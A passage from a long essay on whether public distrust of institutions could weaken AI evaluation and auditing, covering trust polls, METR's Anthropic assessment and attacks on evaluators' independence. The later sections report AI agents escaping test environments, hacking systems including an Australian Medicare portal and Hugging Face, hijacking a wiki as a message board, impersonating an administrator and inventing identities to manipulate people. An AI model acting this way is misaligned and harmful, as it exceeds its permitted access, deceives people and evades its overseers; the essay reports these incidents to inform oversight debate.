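A member of the public cannot do this with METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and has little besides METR's reputation to judge it by. The drop in trust that Altay and colleagues measured did not change how people judged headlines, but the same drop could greatly affect whether they believed an evaluator.

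## Is trust in institutions really collapsing?

A campaign to spread distrust would have to work on a whole population for years, whereas an experiment can change what people read for only a few minutes. The best evidence on that larger scale comes from pollsters who have asked the same questions for decades. In the United States, they find trust in the federal government and the news media close to record lows, which people often describe as a general collapse. If they were right, anyone who wanted the public to ignore findings about AI systems would need to do little more.

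Surveys show that Americans have lost much of their trust in national politics and the press, but much of that loss happened decades ago, and the trust that remains depends heavily on party. Most still trust scientists and local government. In most other countries, Gallup's surveys show no general decline.

### Sixty years of American answers

Most of the fall in Americans' trust in the federal government since 1964 had happened by 1980. Pollsters have asked Americans since 1958 how often they trust "the government in Washington to do what is right", and *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), published by the Pew Research Center, gives the full series. In 1964, 77% answered "just about always" or "most of the time". By October 1980, after the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and years of economic trouble, 25% did, a fall of 52 points. In September 2025 the figure was 17%, another 8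 points lower.

Trust has also recovered more than once. It was above 40% for much of the 1980s, fell to 17% in June 1994, and reached 60% in one poll in the month after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The present level is very low, but Americans were just as distrustful in 1994, before most of them had used the internet. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters a similar question and got 24% in May 2026, after readings between 24% and 29% since November. Because the wording and sample differ, these higher figures don't show a recovery, but they don't show a decline either.

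Gallup, an American polling company, asks about many more institutions. Every year it asks people whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that in June 2026 an average of 27% chose one of the top two answers for the 14 institutions Gallup has rated since 1993, one point above the record low of 2023. All of the 14 except banks and organized labor were at or near their own lows. The sample was 1,001 adults, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

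Gallup asks how much people trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* reported that trust had fallen to 28% by September 2025, and *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reported that it was back up to 33% a year later. The 2025 poll of 1,000 adults had a margin of error of 4 points. If the 2026 poll was similar, chance alone could produce a 5-point rise.

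The table compares the latest American readings with earlier ones. The figures for the courts and local government come from Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025), and those for scientists from Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*

| Institution | Answers that count as trust | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
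|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Does right "just about always" or "most of the time" | 77% (1964) | 17% (September 2025) |
| News media | A great deal or a fair amount | 68–72% (1970s) | 33% (September 2026) |
| Federal courts | A great deal or a fair amount | Over 50% (2012) | 49% (September 2025) |
| Scientists | A great deal or a fair amount | 87% (April 2020) | 77% (October 2025) |
| Local government | A great deal or a fair amount | About the same (1970s) | 65% (September 2025) |

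How much public confidence in scientists has fallen depends heavily on the starting date. Confidence dropped after April 2020, when the pandemic had just begun, but it had reached roughly its present level by December 2021 and has barely moved since. An executive order by President Trump, quoted in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, stated that confidence had fallen significantly over five years, which is true if one starts in April 2020.

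Measured trust also depends on which answers count as trust. Gallup's average of 27% leaves out everybody who has "some" confidence in an institution. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) makes this point about another poll. No source of information in that poll had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust from more than 27% of Americans, but a majority had at least moderate trust in newspapers, television news, public broadcasting and their state government. Somebody with moderate trust in a newspaper may still take its reports seriously.

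### Beyond the United States

Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) covers 20 years of surveys in more than 140 countries. In the median country, confidence in courts, elections, banks and the military is higher than two decades ago, and confidence in the national government is about the same. In 2025 the medians were 72% for the military, 63% for banks, 52% for courts, 50% for governments and 49% for honest elections. Confidence in many of these institutions has fallen in the United States, Britain and France, but Gallup describes those countries as exceptions. Much of the English-language writing about collapsing trust comes from the United States and Britain, which may be why the decline seems universal.

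High trust isn't always good news, though. Median confidence in national governments is 62% in autocracies, against 47% in liberal democracies and 41% in electoral democracies, which have weaker checks on power than liberal ones. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but only 47% there say they have confidence in their elections, so many are evidently willing to criticise something. Confidence in government has also risen in liberal democracies, from a low of 35% in 2012, so autocracies don't account for the whole result.

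*A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined surveys from 1958 to 2019 and found that trust in parliaments and governments had fallen in democracies, while trust in the police, courts and civil services had held steadier. This is compatible with Gallup's result, since some of the rise after 2012 may be a recovery from an unusually bad period.

This split matters for AI because a government institute that tests models is more like a civil service than a parliament. If the public sees the institute that way, it may keep the steadier trust that civil services receive. But a parliament would give the institute its legal powers, and politicians would argue about those powers in public, which could make people see the institute as political too.

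Trust in scientists is high almost everywhere. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that most trusted scientists and a majority wanted them more involved in policymaking, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*. They conducted the survey in 2022 and 2023, so by itself it can't show whether trust has risen or fallen over time.

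The newest global evidence comes from the British research foundation Wellcome (2026), which drew on surveys of more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) reported Wellcome's finding that trust in science had fallen back to its pre-pandemic level, with the largest fall among financially insecure people. The pandemic seems to have raised trust for a while in much of the world. In the United States, however, confidence in scientists ended up below its pre-pandemic level. The same may be true in Britain, where Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026) described a long-running survey in which people viewed scientists less positively than before the pandemic, though still mostly favourably.

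### Trust that changes sides

Americans' trust in the federal government clearly depends on who won the last election, whereas blanket doubt would not. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time, in the Pew polls before and after the last two changes of president.

| Date | President | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
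|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Trump | 12% | 28% | 20% |
| April 2021 | Biden | 36% | 9% | 24% |
| May 2024 | Biden | 35% | 11% | 22% |
| September 2025 | Trump | 9% | 26% | 17% |

Large numbers of people changed their minds in opposite directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the last column looks like a slow decline in trust across the public. The total fell between 2024 and 2025 because trust dropped 26 points among Democrats and rose only 15 among Republicans.

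Gallup's figures show even larger swings. In September 2025, 92% of Republicans trusted the executive branch, up 83 points in a year, compared with 4% of Democrats. Gallup also found that since the 1970s, average trust across five questions about the federal government has fallen by 35 points among opponents of the sitting president and by only 6 among supporters. Opponents used to give the government some credit as an institution, but now they mostly judge it by who runs it.

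Party allegiance doesn't explain the whole decline. People who identify with neither party have no side that wins or loses elections, yet their trust fell by 26 points over the same period. In Pew's surveys, trust also fell sharply among supporters of the president's own party. In 1964, under a Democratic president, 80% of Democrats trusted Washington to do what is right most of the time, compared with 26% of Republicans under Trump in 2025.

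Question wording must account for much of the difference between Pew and Gallup. In the same month of 2025, 26% of Republicans told Pew they trusted "the government in Washington", and 92% told Gallup they trusted the executive branch. A headline about trust in government could use either number, but Gallup's question is close to asking whether people trust the president. Pew's question covers the whole government and sets a higher standard, because respondents have to trust it to do right "most of the time" rather than just have a fair amount of trust in it.

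Attitudes to particular institutions follow the same pattern. In June 2026, Republicans' confidence in the military, the police, the Supreme Court and organized religion was 40 to 46 points higher than Democrats'. Democrats were more confident in universities, public schools, trade unions and newspapers. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, based on surveys in 2025 and 2026, concluded that party, place and economic security increasingly divided Americans over whom to trust, but that their trust had not "simply evaporated".

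Trust in the media follows the presidency less closely. Only 8% of Republicans trusted the mass media in September 2025, when Trump had already been back in office for eight months. A year later 22% did, while trust among Democrats barely changed, from 51% to 50%. A change of president can't have caused the rise among Republicans. Even very deep distrust can therefore ease within a year.

### Do people who distrust one institution distrust them all?

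Falling averages don't show whether distrust is general, because the people who lose trust in newspapers may not be the ones who lose trust in the police. Correlations between individual answers would show this more directly. Gallup's published reports give a separate total for each institution instead, but those totals still limit how many people can distrust everything.

In the September 2025 poll, 70% of Americans had little or no trust in the news media and 65% trusted their local government. Those shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of Americans trusted their local government but had little or no trust in the media. Even larger shares of each party trusted one institution but not another. At least 84% of Republicans trusted the executive branch but not the media, since 92% trusted the executive branch and only 8% trusted the media. At least 75% of Democrats trusted their local government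 but not the executive branch.

People who distrust every source must distrust even the most trusted one. 77% of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, so at most about 23% can distrust every source. The limit is lower in Britain if distrust is defined more strictly, as rating trust in scientists at three or less out of ten. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reported on a King's College London survey of 4,262 adults in which only 5% gave a score that low, while 63% gave seven or more. The true limits could be somewhat higher, because polls may miss some deeply distrustful people, who have little reason to talk to pollsters.

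Voters for radical right parties, an obvious group to check for general distrust, do have less confidence in institutions overall, but the gap is small. Gallup measured how many of five institutions supporters of different European parties had confidence in. Supporters of the parties furthest to the right, such as Alternative for Germany and Reform UK, had confidence in at most 2.8 on average, compared with 3.3 or 3.4 for supporters of parties near the centre.

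Pew asks about eight groups, including scientists, journalists, the military and business leaders, and confidence in all eight fell between 2020 and 2023. That suggests a more general loss of trust, but confidence has since held steady or risen for every group. If distrust were spreading from one source to the next in a lasting way, it would not have stopped everywhere at once, so the fall looks more like the end of the goodwill that many institutions enjoyed early in the pandemic.

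The loss of trust in fellow citizens is harder to dismiss. Gallup asks how much people trust the American people to make judgments about the country's issues under their democratic system. Trust has fallen by about 30 points since the 1970s, to 53% in September 2025. It fell by similar amounts among Republicans, Democrats and independents, so party allegiance cannot explain the decline. The decline also weakens the case that people will rely on one another instead of experts.

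People can also come to distrust a single source on many subjects. For *State of the Facts 2026*, AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,036 Americans how much they trusted federal information on 11 subjects. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust fell on all 11 between 2024 and 2026, including from 26% to 18% for inflation, from 25% to 15% for jobs and from 26% to 16% for health care. But in a separate press release, AP-NORC (2026) attributed the changes to shifts along party lines, so the declines may largely be the usual reaction to a new president.

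### What people say and what they rely on

Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that growing distrust of institutions, economic insecurity and strong party identity predispose people to seek alternative sources of information. AI chatbots could be one such source. Radcliffe and Burton noted that the share of Americans who think chatbots' information is always or often factual doubled between 2024 and 2026, but only from 8% to 16%. They also cite a May 2026 Gallup poll in which just 2% named chatbots among their top three news sources.

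Far more Americans use AI to find information than express strong trust in it. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 42% of Americans said they used chatbots to search for information, and 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. AP-NORC found that only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable and factual. When AP-NORC asked how people would check information about the 2026 elections, 37% said they would search the internet, and no other method exceeded 8%. Many of them would presumably read an AI summary first.

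Stated trust differs from reliance, which means acting on what a source says. People may rely on a source they distrust because it is free and quick, or say they trust their doctor and then ignore the advice. Survey questions measure stated trust, but an evaluator whose findings should lead people to act needs them to rely on those findings.

General questions also tend to produce more distrust than specific ones. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) describes surveys from 2021 to 2026 in which Americans' confidence in national health institutions had fallen since Trump's return to office, but their confidence in their own healthcare provider had not. Only about a third of Americans trust the mass media to report the news fully and fairly, but over 60% have at least moderate trust in newspapers and television stations to report who won an election.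 The second question sets a lower bar, but it also concerns something a news organisation can easily get right.

People can value the work of checking without much trusting those who do it. Eddy (2026) reported in *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* that 80% of Americans held this view, up from 75% in September 2025. These are largely the same people who tell Gallup that they distrust the media. Similarly, in a 2026 poll by the research firm SSRS, only 47% of respondents tended to trust federal statistics, down from 53% the year before, but 70% said public officials needed them to make good decisions.

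This could reassure AI evaluators, whose job is also to check. Someone can doubt a particular tester and still want companies to face outside tests. But supporting checks in principle won't make anyone believe an unwelcome result.

### Falls in trust that people have reason for

In an experiment on headlines, researchers know which headlines are true, but a pollster who finds that trust in government has fallen by 10 points doesn't know how much trust the government deserved before or after.

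Some declines in trust seem justified. Americans trusted their government less after Watergate, when it had deceived them. Gallup lists clergy abuse scandals among the reasons confidence in religious institutions fell. In both cases, steady trust would have been a worse sign, because it would have meant that people weren't paying attention to how the institution behaved.

The reasons people give can help separate deserved distrust from blanket suspicion. In December 2025 the polling firm Echelon Insights found that 47% of Americans did not trust the government's economic statistics. Of those, 60% said the numbers didn't accurately measure the experiences of real people, and 35% said somebody was faking or manipulating the data. Statisticians could answer the first complaint by publishing figures for different regions or income groups, but more data from the same office would do much less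 to reassure people who think the data is faked or manipulated.

The poll suggests that roughly one American in six (35% of the 47% who distrust these figures) both distrusts them and suspects deceit. A headline that 47% distrust the figures makes this group look almost three times as large. Even the people who suspect deceit are not necessarily wrong, because governments do sometimes falsify statistics.

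### Whom people would believe about AI

Few surveys ask whom people would believe about the risks of AI, and even fewer ask about outside evaluators or whistleblowers. Surveys about AI more often ask what people think of the technology. For example, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked members of the public and people who work on AI about its benefits and risks, its creativity, whether it could be conscious and how companies should treat copyright. Anyone who wants to know how the public would receive a warning from an outside evaluator such as METR has to infer it from questions about other groups.

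In Gallup's June 2026 poll, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, down from 32% in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in one year, and no other institution Gallup rated had a comparable increase. The question doesn't mention AI, and some respondents were probably thinking of social media or online shopping. Still, a developer's assurance that its own model is safe will do little to persuade the 41%.

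People also seem to have less trust in scientists who work for companies. In the King's College London survey, 34% of British adults had high trust in scientists at private companies and 42% in scientists who work for the government, compared with 63% for scientists overall. By this measure, a government testing institute would have a modest advantage over a developer's own safety team. A nonprofit evaluator may do better than either if people think of its staff simply as scientists. It may do worse if they learn that, like METR, it works inside the companies it assesses, because the access that makes it better informed could also make it look less independent.

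Expertise alone won't solve this, because the same survey found that judgments of scientists' expertise mattered less than whether people felt that scientists were "on the side of people like them". Evaluators may have trouble convincing the public of that, since many of them come from the same profession as the people they check. The industry's interests can conflict with the public's over copyright, for example. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of the 76 people who worked on AI favoured letting companies train models on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4% of the 212 members of the public. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large.

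In the AP-NORC poll, 60% of Americans said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, compared with 49% if scientists had verified it and 39% if it came from a nonpartisan source. Earlier in 2026, Wellcome described a group of less trusting Britons, whom it called "Dissenting Disruptors", as not necessarily hostile to science but keen to verify information for themselves. Publishing data and methods should help evaluators earn these people's trust, but evaluators of advanced AI often cannot do this because so much of their evidence is confidential.

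A pollster could measure trust in evaluators fairly cheaply by describing the same dangerous flaw to several thousand people and varying only whether the source is the developer, a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or a former employee. If the answers hardly differed by source, people would be either reacting to the warning itself or doubting every source equally. If they differed a lot, distrust would be selective, and it would matter very much who delivers the finding. Repeating the experiment with a finding that the model is safe would show whether people doubt evaluators in general or only those who report unwelcome findings.

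## Would public distrust weaken AI testing and audits?

Surveys can estimate how many people would doubt an AI evaluator, but that doubt matters only if it influences somebody who decides what happens next. It has little effect on engineers who can see a fault for themselves, but it can influence a minister deciding whether to pay for next year's tests. Its effect also depends heavily on whether any law requires somebody to act on the evaluator's findings.

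### How outsiders check developers in late 2026

Government testing is mostly voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release because developers let them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they did. OpenAI also had no obligation to listen to AISI. The White House relies on a voluntary framework too, and an official there told Curi that the companies understood it well enough.

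Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also work by agreement with developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

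Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, to work on embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

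Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from the provider, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the Commission may have to show that its new powers apply.

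### What an audit can rule out

The less auditors can examine, the more readers of an audit have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make explicit how much trust an audit requires.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What the reader still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | The company's own statements, and that it is hiding nothing | $300,000–$600,000 |
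| 2, moderate | Months at least; internal records, staff interviews, the system with its safeguards off | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, rules that staff don't follow | That the samples were typical and nobody set out to deceive | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
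| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

A typical finding at level 1 would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding can be true of the system but still mislead people about the company, which may be using a more dangerous model internally. The product can also change after the audit if someone swaps a filter or gives the model a new tool. At level 2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and they rerun some of the company's tests to see whether the company described them honestly.

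Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 might be by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. At least where the stakes are very high, even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believes that a company will use every opportunity to deceive its auditors. Level 4, which takes its standard of proof from arms control, is meant for that person.

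The scale mainly measures how much the reader has to trust the company. Trust in the auditor is a separate problem, and the first two levels do less about it, since one organisation can carry out the whole audit. At level 3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Level 4 adds several teams with no shared dependencies, which is the feature most likely to move a reader who suspects that all evaluators answer to the same people. The safeguards that a very distrustful public would want are therefore mostly ones that nobody can yet provide. (Staff of METR, Apollo and other evaluators helped to write the paper, and would gain from more demand for audits, but the limits it describes are hardly a sales pitch.)

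### What a distrustful reader can check in METR's assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 looks like level 2 in depth of access, though it covered only one subject. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

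The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of a public index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

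A reader who trusts nobody can still evaluate some of this evidence. The public range of estimates includes figures that make the headline look weaker, which someone trying to frighten people would have been tempted to leave out. A reader can also collect the scores of Anthropic's released models. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone using only those scores could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. That argument fails once the scores of unreleased models are included, but those scores come from Anthropic.

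Outsiders cannot check the interviews, the 80% guess, or Anthropic's redacted analysis of what might slow its research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information. In the pilot earlier that year, by contrast, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.

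The redaction terms Anthropic described in October are narrower than those for this assessment, so later assessments may reveal more. However, a category such as model architecture could still cover a lot of information.

Two critics of METR would read the result very differently. Gyges expects METR to go easy on Anthropic, so a harsh review counts against that view. METR (2026) wrote one in May, saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed. On Bass's account, METR is protecting the value of Anthropic's shares if it agrees that past risks were low, and feeding the fear that the network supposedly sells if it warns of acceleration. Further evidence from METR could not persuade a reader who thinks this way, because any result would fit the account.

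Expert readers responded more as the model of testimony predicts. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wanted fewer redactions but accepted that the public figures were only the part of its case that METR was free to publish. He changed his forecast only slightly because he had expected much the same, while many others shortened their timelines. Five days after publication, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models, so the statement can't simply be attributed to METR's work. Still, the statement didn't depend on the public believing METR.

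### The "AI safety blob"

The September attacks on METR began after Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies, and they spread quickly from social media to more established outlets. Bass posted on September 14. Three days later, the *Washington Examiner* published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), which made a similar charge. Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) on September 21.

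The foundation describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. It adds that investors in AI companies also support the bodies that assess those companies. It compares the people involved to researchers who worked against disinformation on social media, and calls both groups partisan experts posing as neutral ones.

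Much of the foundation's evidence concerns individuals. It cites Aviv Ovadya, for example, who wrote to Facebook's Oversight Board in 2021 suggesting ways to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, such as delays and expert review. He later advised OpenAI on a grant programme, but that programme was for involving the public in setting rules for AI, not for testing models. The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. An opinion on immigration is no reason to expect a mistake in a benchmark score, though it may well put off readers who disagree with it.

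Gyges traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient, the main source of grants for nonprofit work on AI, has ties to Anthropic. Its principal donors are investors in the company, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everybody involved intended the RAND money for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

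Other parts of the charge about money and staff are also accurate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that the next round of such funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. One of the lead outside investigators of that break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $548,000, including matching funds, from money supplied by Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

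METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. METR also refuses donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. It names its supporters, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI. This refutes Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. But some of METR's money could still come from people who grow richer when Anthropic does, because a ban on gifts from employees doesn't cover gifts from investors. As Gyges notes, free use of Anthropic's models is also worth a lot of money.

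Evaluators have also tried to answer doubts about their independence with a written standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. He found the same names on several boards and a chief executive who used to advise OpenAI. After people involved pointed him to AEF-1, he listed gaps in the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He wrote that its employment check misses recent industry jobs and pending job offers, that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no rule can stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

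Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings of AI doom as crank claims, so he isn't defending the evaluators' cause. Yet a better draft of AEF-1 could meet most of his objections. The foundation's objections are much harder to meet. The ties it points to are a good reason to discount METR's view of Anthropic somewhat, and to want a second opinion from a body with different donors. But the foundation puts developers, donors, journalists and evaluators into one blob, which leaves very few people who could supply that opinion.

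### Which audiences public distrust reaches

A regulator with legal powers is well protected from public distrust. The Commission's staff can examine a model themselves, and the Commission can impose fines without public approval. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, so an attack on METR might cast doubt on that advice, but the office could find another adviser. American officials have fewer powers, so more depends on whom they choose to believe. Three days before the foundation published its article, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives already saw the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Those views may not have come from any campaign, since officials can see the ties themselves.

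When evidence is in doubt, a court can order a company to produce documents and let each side question the other's experts under oath. OpenAI could face this scrutiny, since Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general had sued it over alleged harm to minors. General suspicion might influence jurors, but a specific conflict of interest is more useful to an opposing lawyer. Gyges predicts that a court would call METR's relationship with Anthropic "incestuous". If so, METR's findings could be less persuasive in court than in newspapers, because few newspaper readers know which of the people involved used to live together.

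Boards and insurers can ask for more detail than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give full reports to a company's board and executives while publishing a summary or a redacted version. An insurer that covers AI risks loses money if it misjudges them, so it has reason to read an audit carefully whatever the public thinks of auditors. But some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and an insurer that does exclude it no longer has that reason. Public distrust can also affect boards indirectly, since directors may worry less about a damning audit if they expect customers to dismiss it.

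Foreign governments already distrust each other's claims. A Chinese official probably wouldn't take an American nonprofit's word about an American company, even if Americans admired the nonprofit. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that governments can agree on verification despite such distrust, though Siegel warns that private companies own most AI, unlike nuclear weapons. The obstacle to verifying an AI treaty is that level 4 audits don't exist yet. Domestic opinion would matter mainly when a legislature had to approve the treaty.

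Voters see the least evidence and have no power to demand more, but distrustful voters don't necessarily want less checking. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin write that it reported no new donations in the last full quarter before the November midterms. Voters wanted AI regulated, and rival funds favouring safety had become a major force.

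### Distrust that developers earned

Developers have given voters good reasons to want outside checks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians who trusted OpenAI less after this were responding to real evidence about the company.

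There was another late disclosure. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They also created an account that imitated an administrator's name by replacing one Latin letter with a Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the news came out.

In Australia, public distrust led to pressure for tougher rules, the opposite of what a campaign of general doubt would aim for. People who distrust a developer have more reason to want an independent evaluator to examine it. That changes if they think the developer controls the evaluator, because each scandal at the company then also reduces the evaluator's credibility. METR's ties to Anthropic are therefore a liability even if they have never influenced a finding.

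Evaluators can also have accidents. During AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. AISI, a government institute, published a report on the incident. A hostile reader could cite that report as proof that testers are as reckless as developers, but hiding the incident would have given people a much better reason to distrust the institute.

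### How distrust could do damage indirectly

Public distrust could reduce the number of findings, even if the people who read them believe them. A government can close an institute, cut its budget or keep its work from the public. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* (June 2026) that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Nothing suggests that public distrust caused this, but officials face less opposition to silencing a body when few voters care about losing it.

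Private evaluators face a similar problem with donors. METR is funded by donations, and deeper audits could cost millions of dollars a year. If controversy drove away mainstream foundations or a government body such as AISI, the donors most likely to stay would be those already committed to AI safety. Many of them have money in AI companies, so the campaign would make its own complaint about METR's funding more accurate.

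A developer can also withdraw access. Anthropic could remove METR's team at any time, and a public row about METR's ties would give it a respectable reason. It could say it was switching to a less controversial evaluator, perhaps Accenture, even though Accenture sells help with using AI and is investing alongside Anthropic. So far Anthropic has done the opposite. It announced METR's employee-like access a month after the attacks, and in November METR published conclusions that were awkward for the company.

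Harassment and departures are the least documented danger, but METR is small enough for them to matter. It has about 35 employees, including six at Anthropic, and losing three of those six would halve the team. The September attacks focused on personal matters such as a marriage and a chief executive's politics, which could make the job less attractive to people who could earn far more at the companies they assess. Staff who leave are also hard to replace, because most people with the right skills have worked in the industry or have friends there, and critics would hold that against them too.

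### Where auditing needs public belief

Public belief in an evaluator's findings matters most when the evaluator can put pressure on developers only by publishing. In the United States, a developer that ignores METR or CAISI mainly risks embarrassment, and it avoids even that if nobody believes the findings. Public belief also matters for promises such as the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, because their main reason to keep such promises is to protect their reputations. Creating new legal powers also requires some public belief, or at least enough public concern for legislators to take up the subject.

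Tests and audits need much less public trust when their results go to people competent to judge them. Engineers can reproduce a flaw, a board can read the unredacted report, and the Commission can test the model again. A specific doubt about METR's funding gives these readers a reason to check its work, and they can do so. Law gives the strongest protection against distrust, but the effect of distrust on a release still depends on whether the developer has to prove the model safe or someone else has to prove it dangerous. Legal protection also may not last, because politicians wrote the Commission's powers and can amend them.

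METR's redacted evidence falls between these two situations. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. A subpoena would give members of Congress a legal right to see the evidence, so they could judge METR's reasoning with expert help instead of taking it on trust. But members would have to vote for the subpoena, and those whose voters regard METR as part of a blob would have little reason to.

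## What happens to whistleblowers when every source is suspect?

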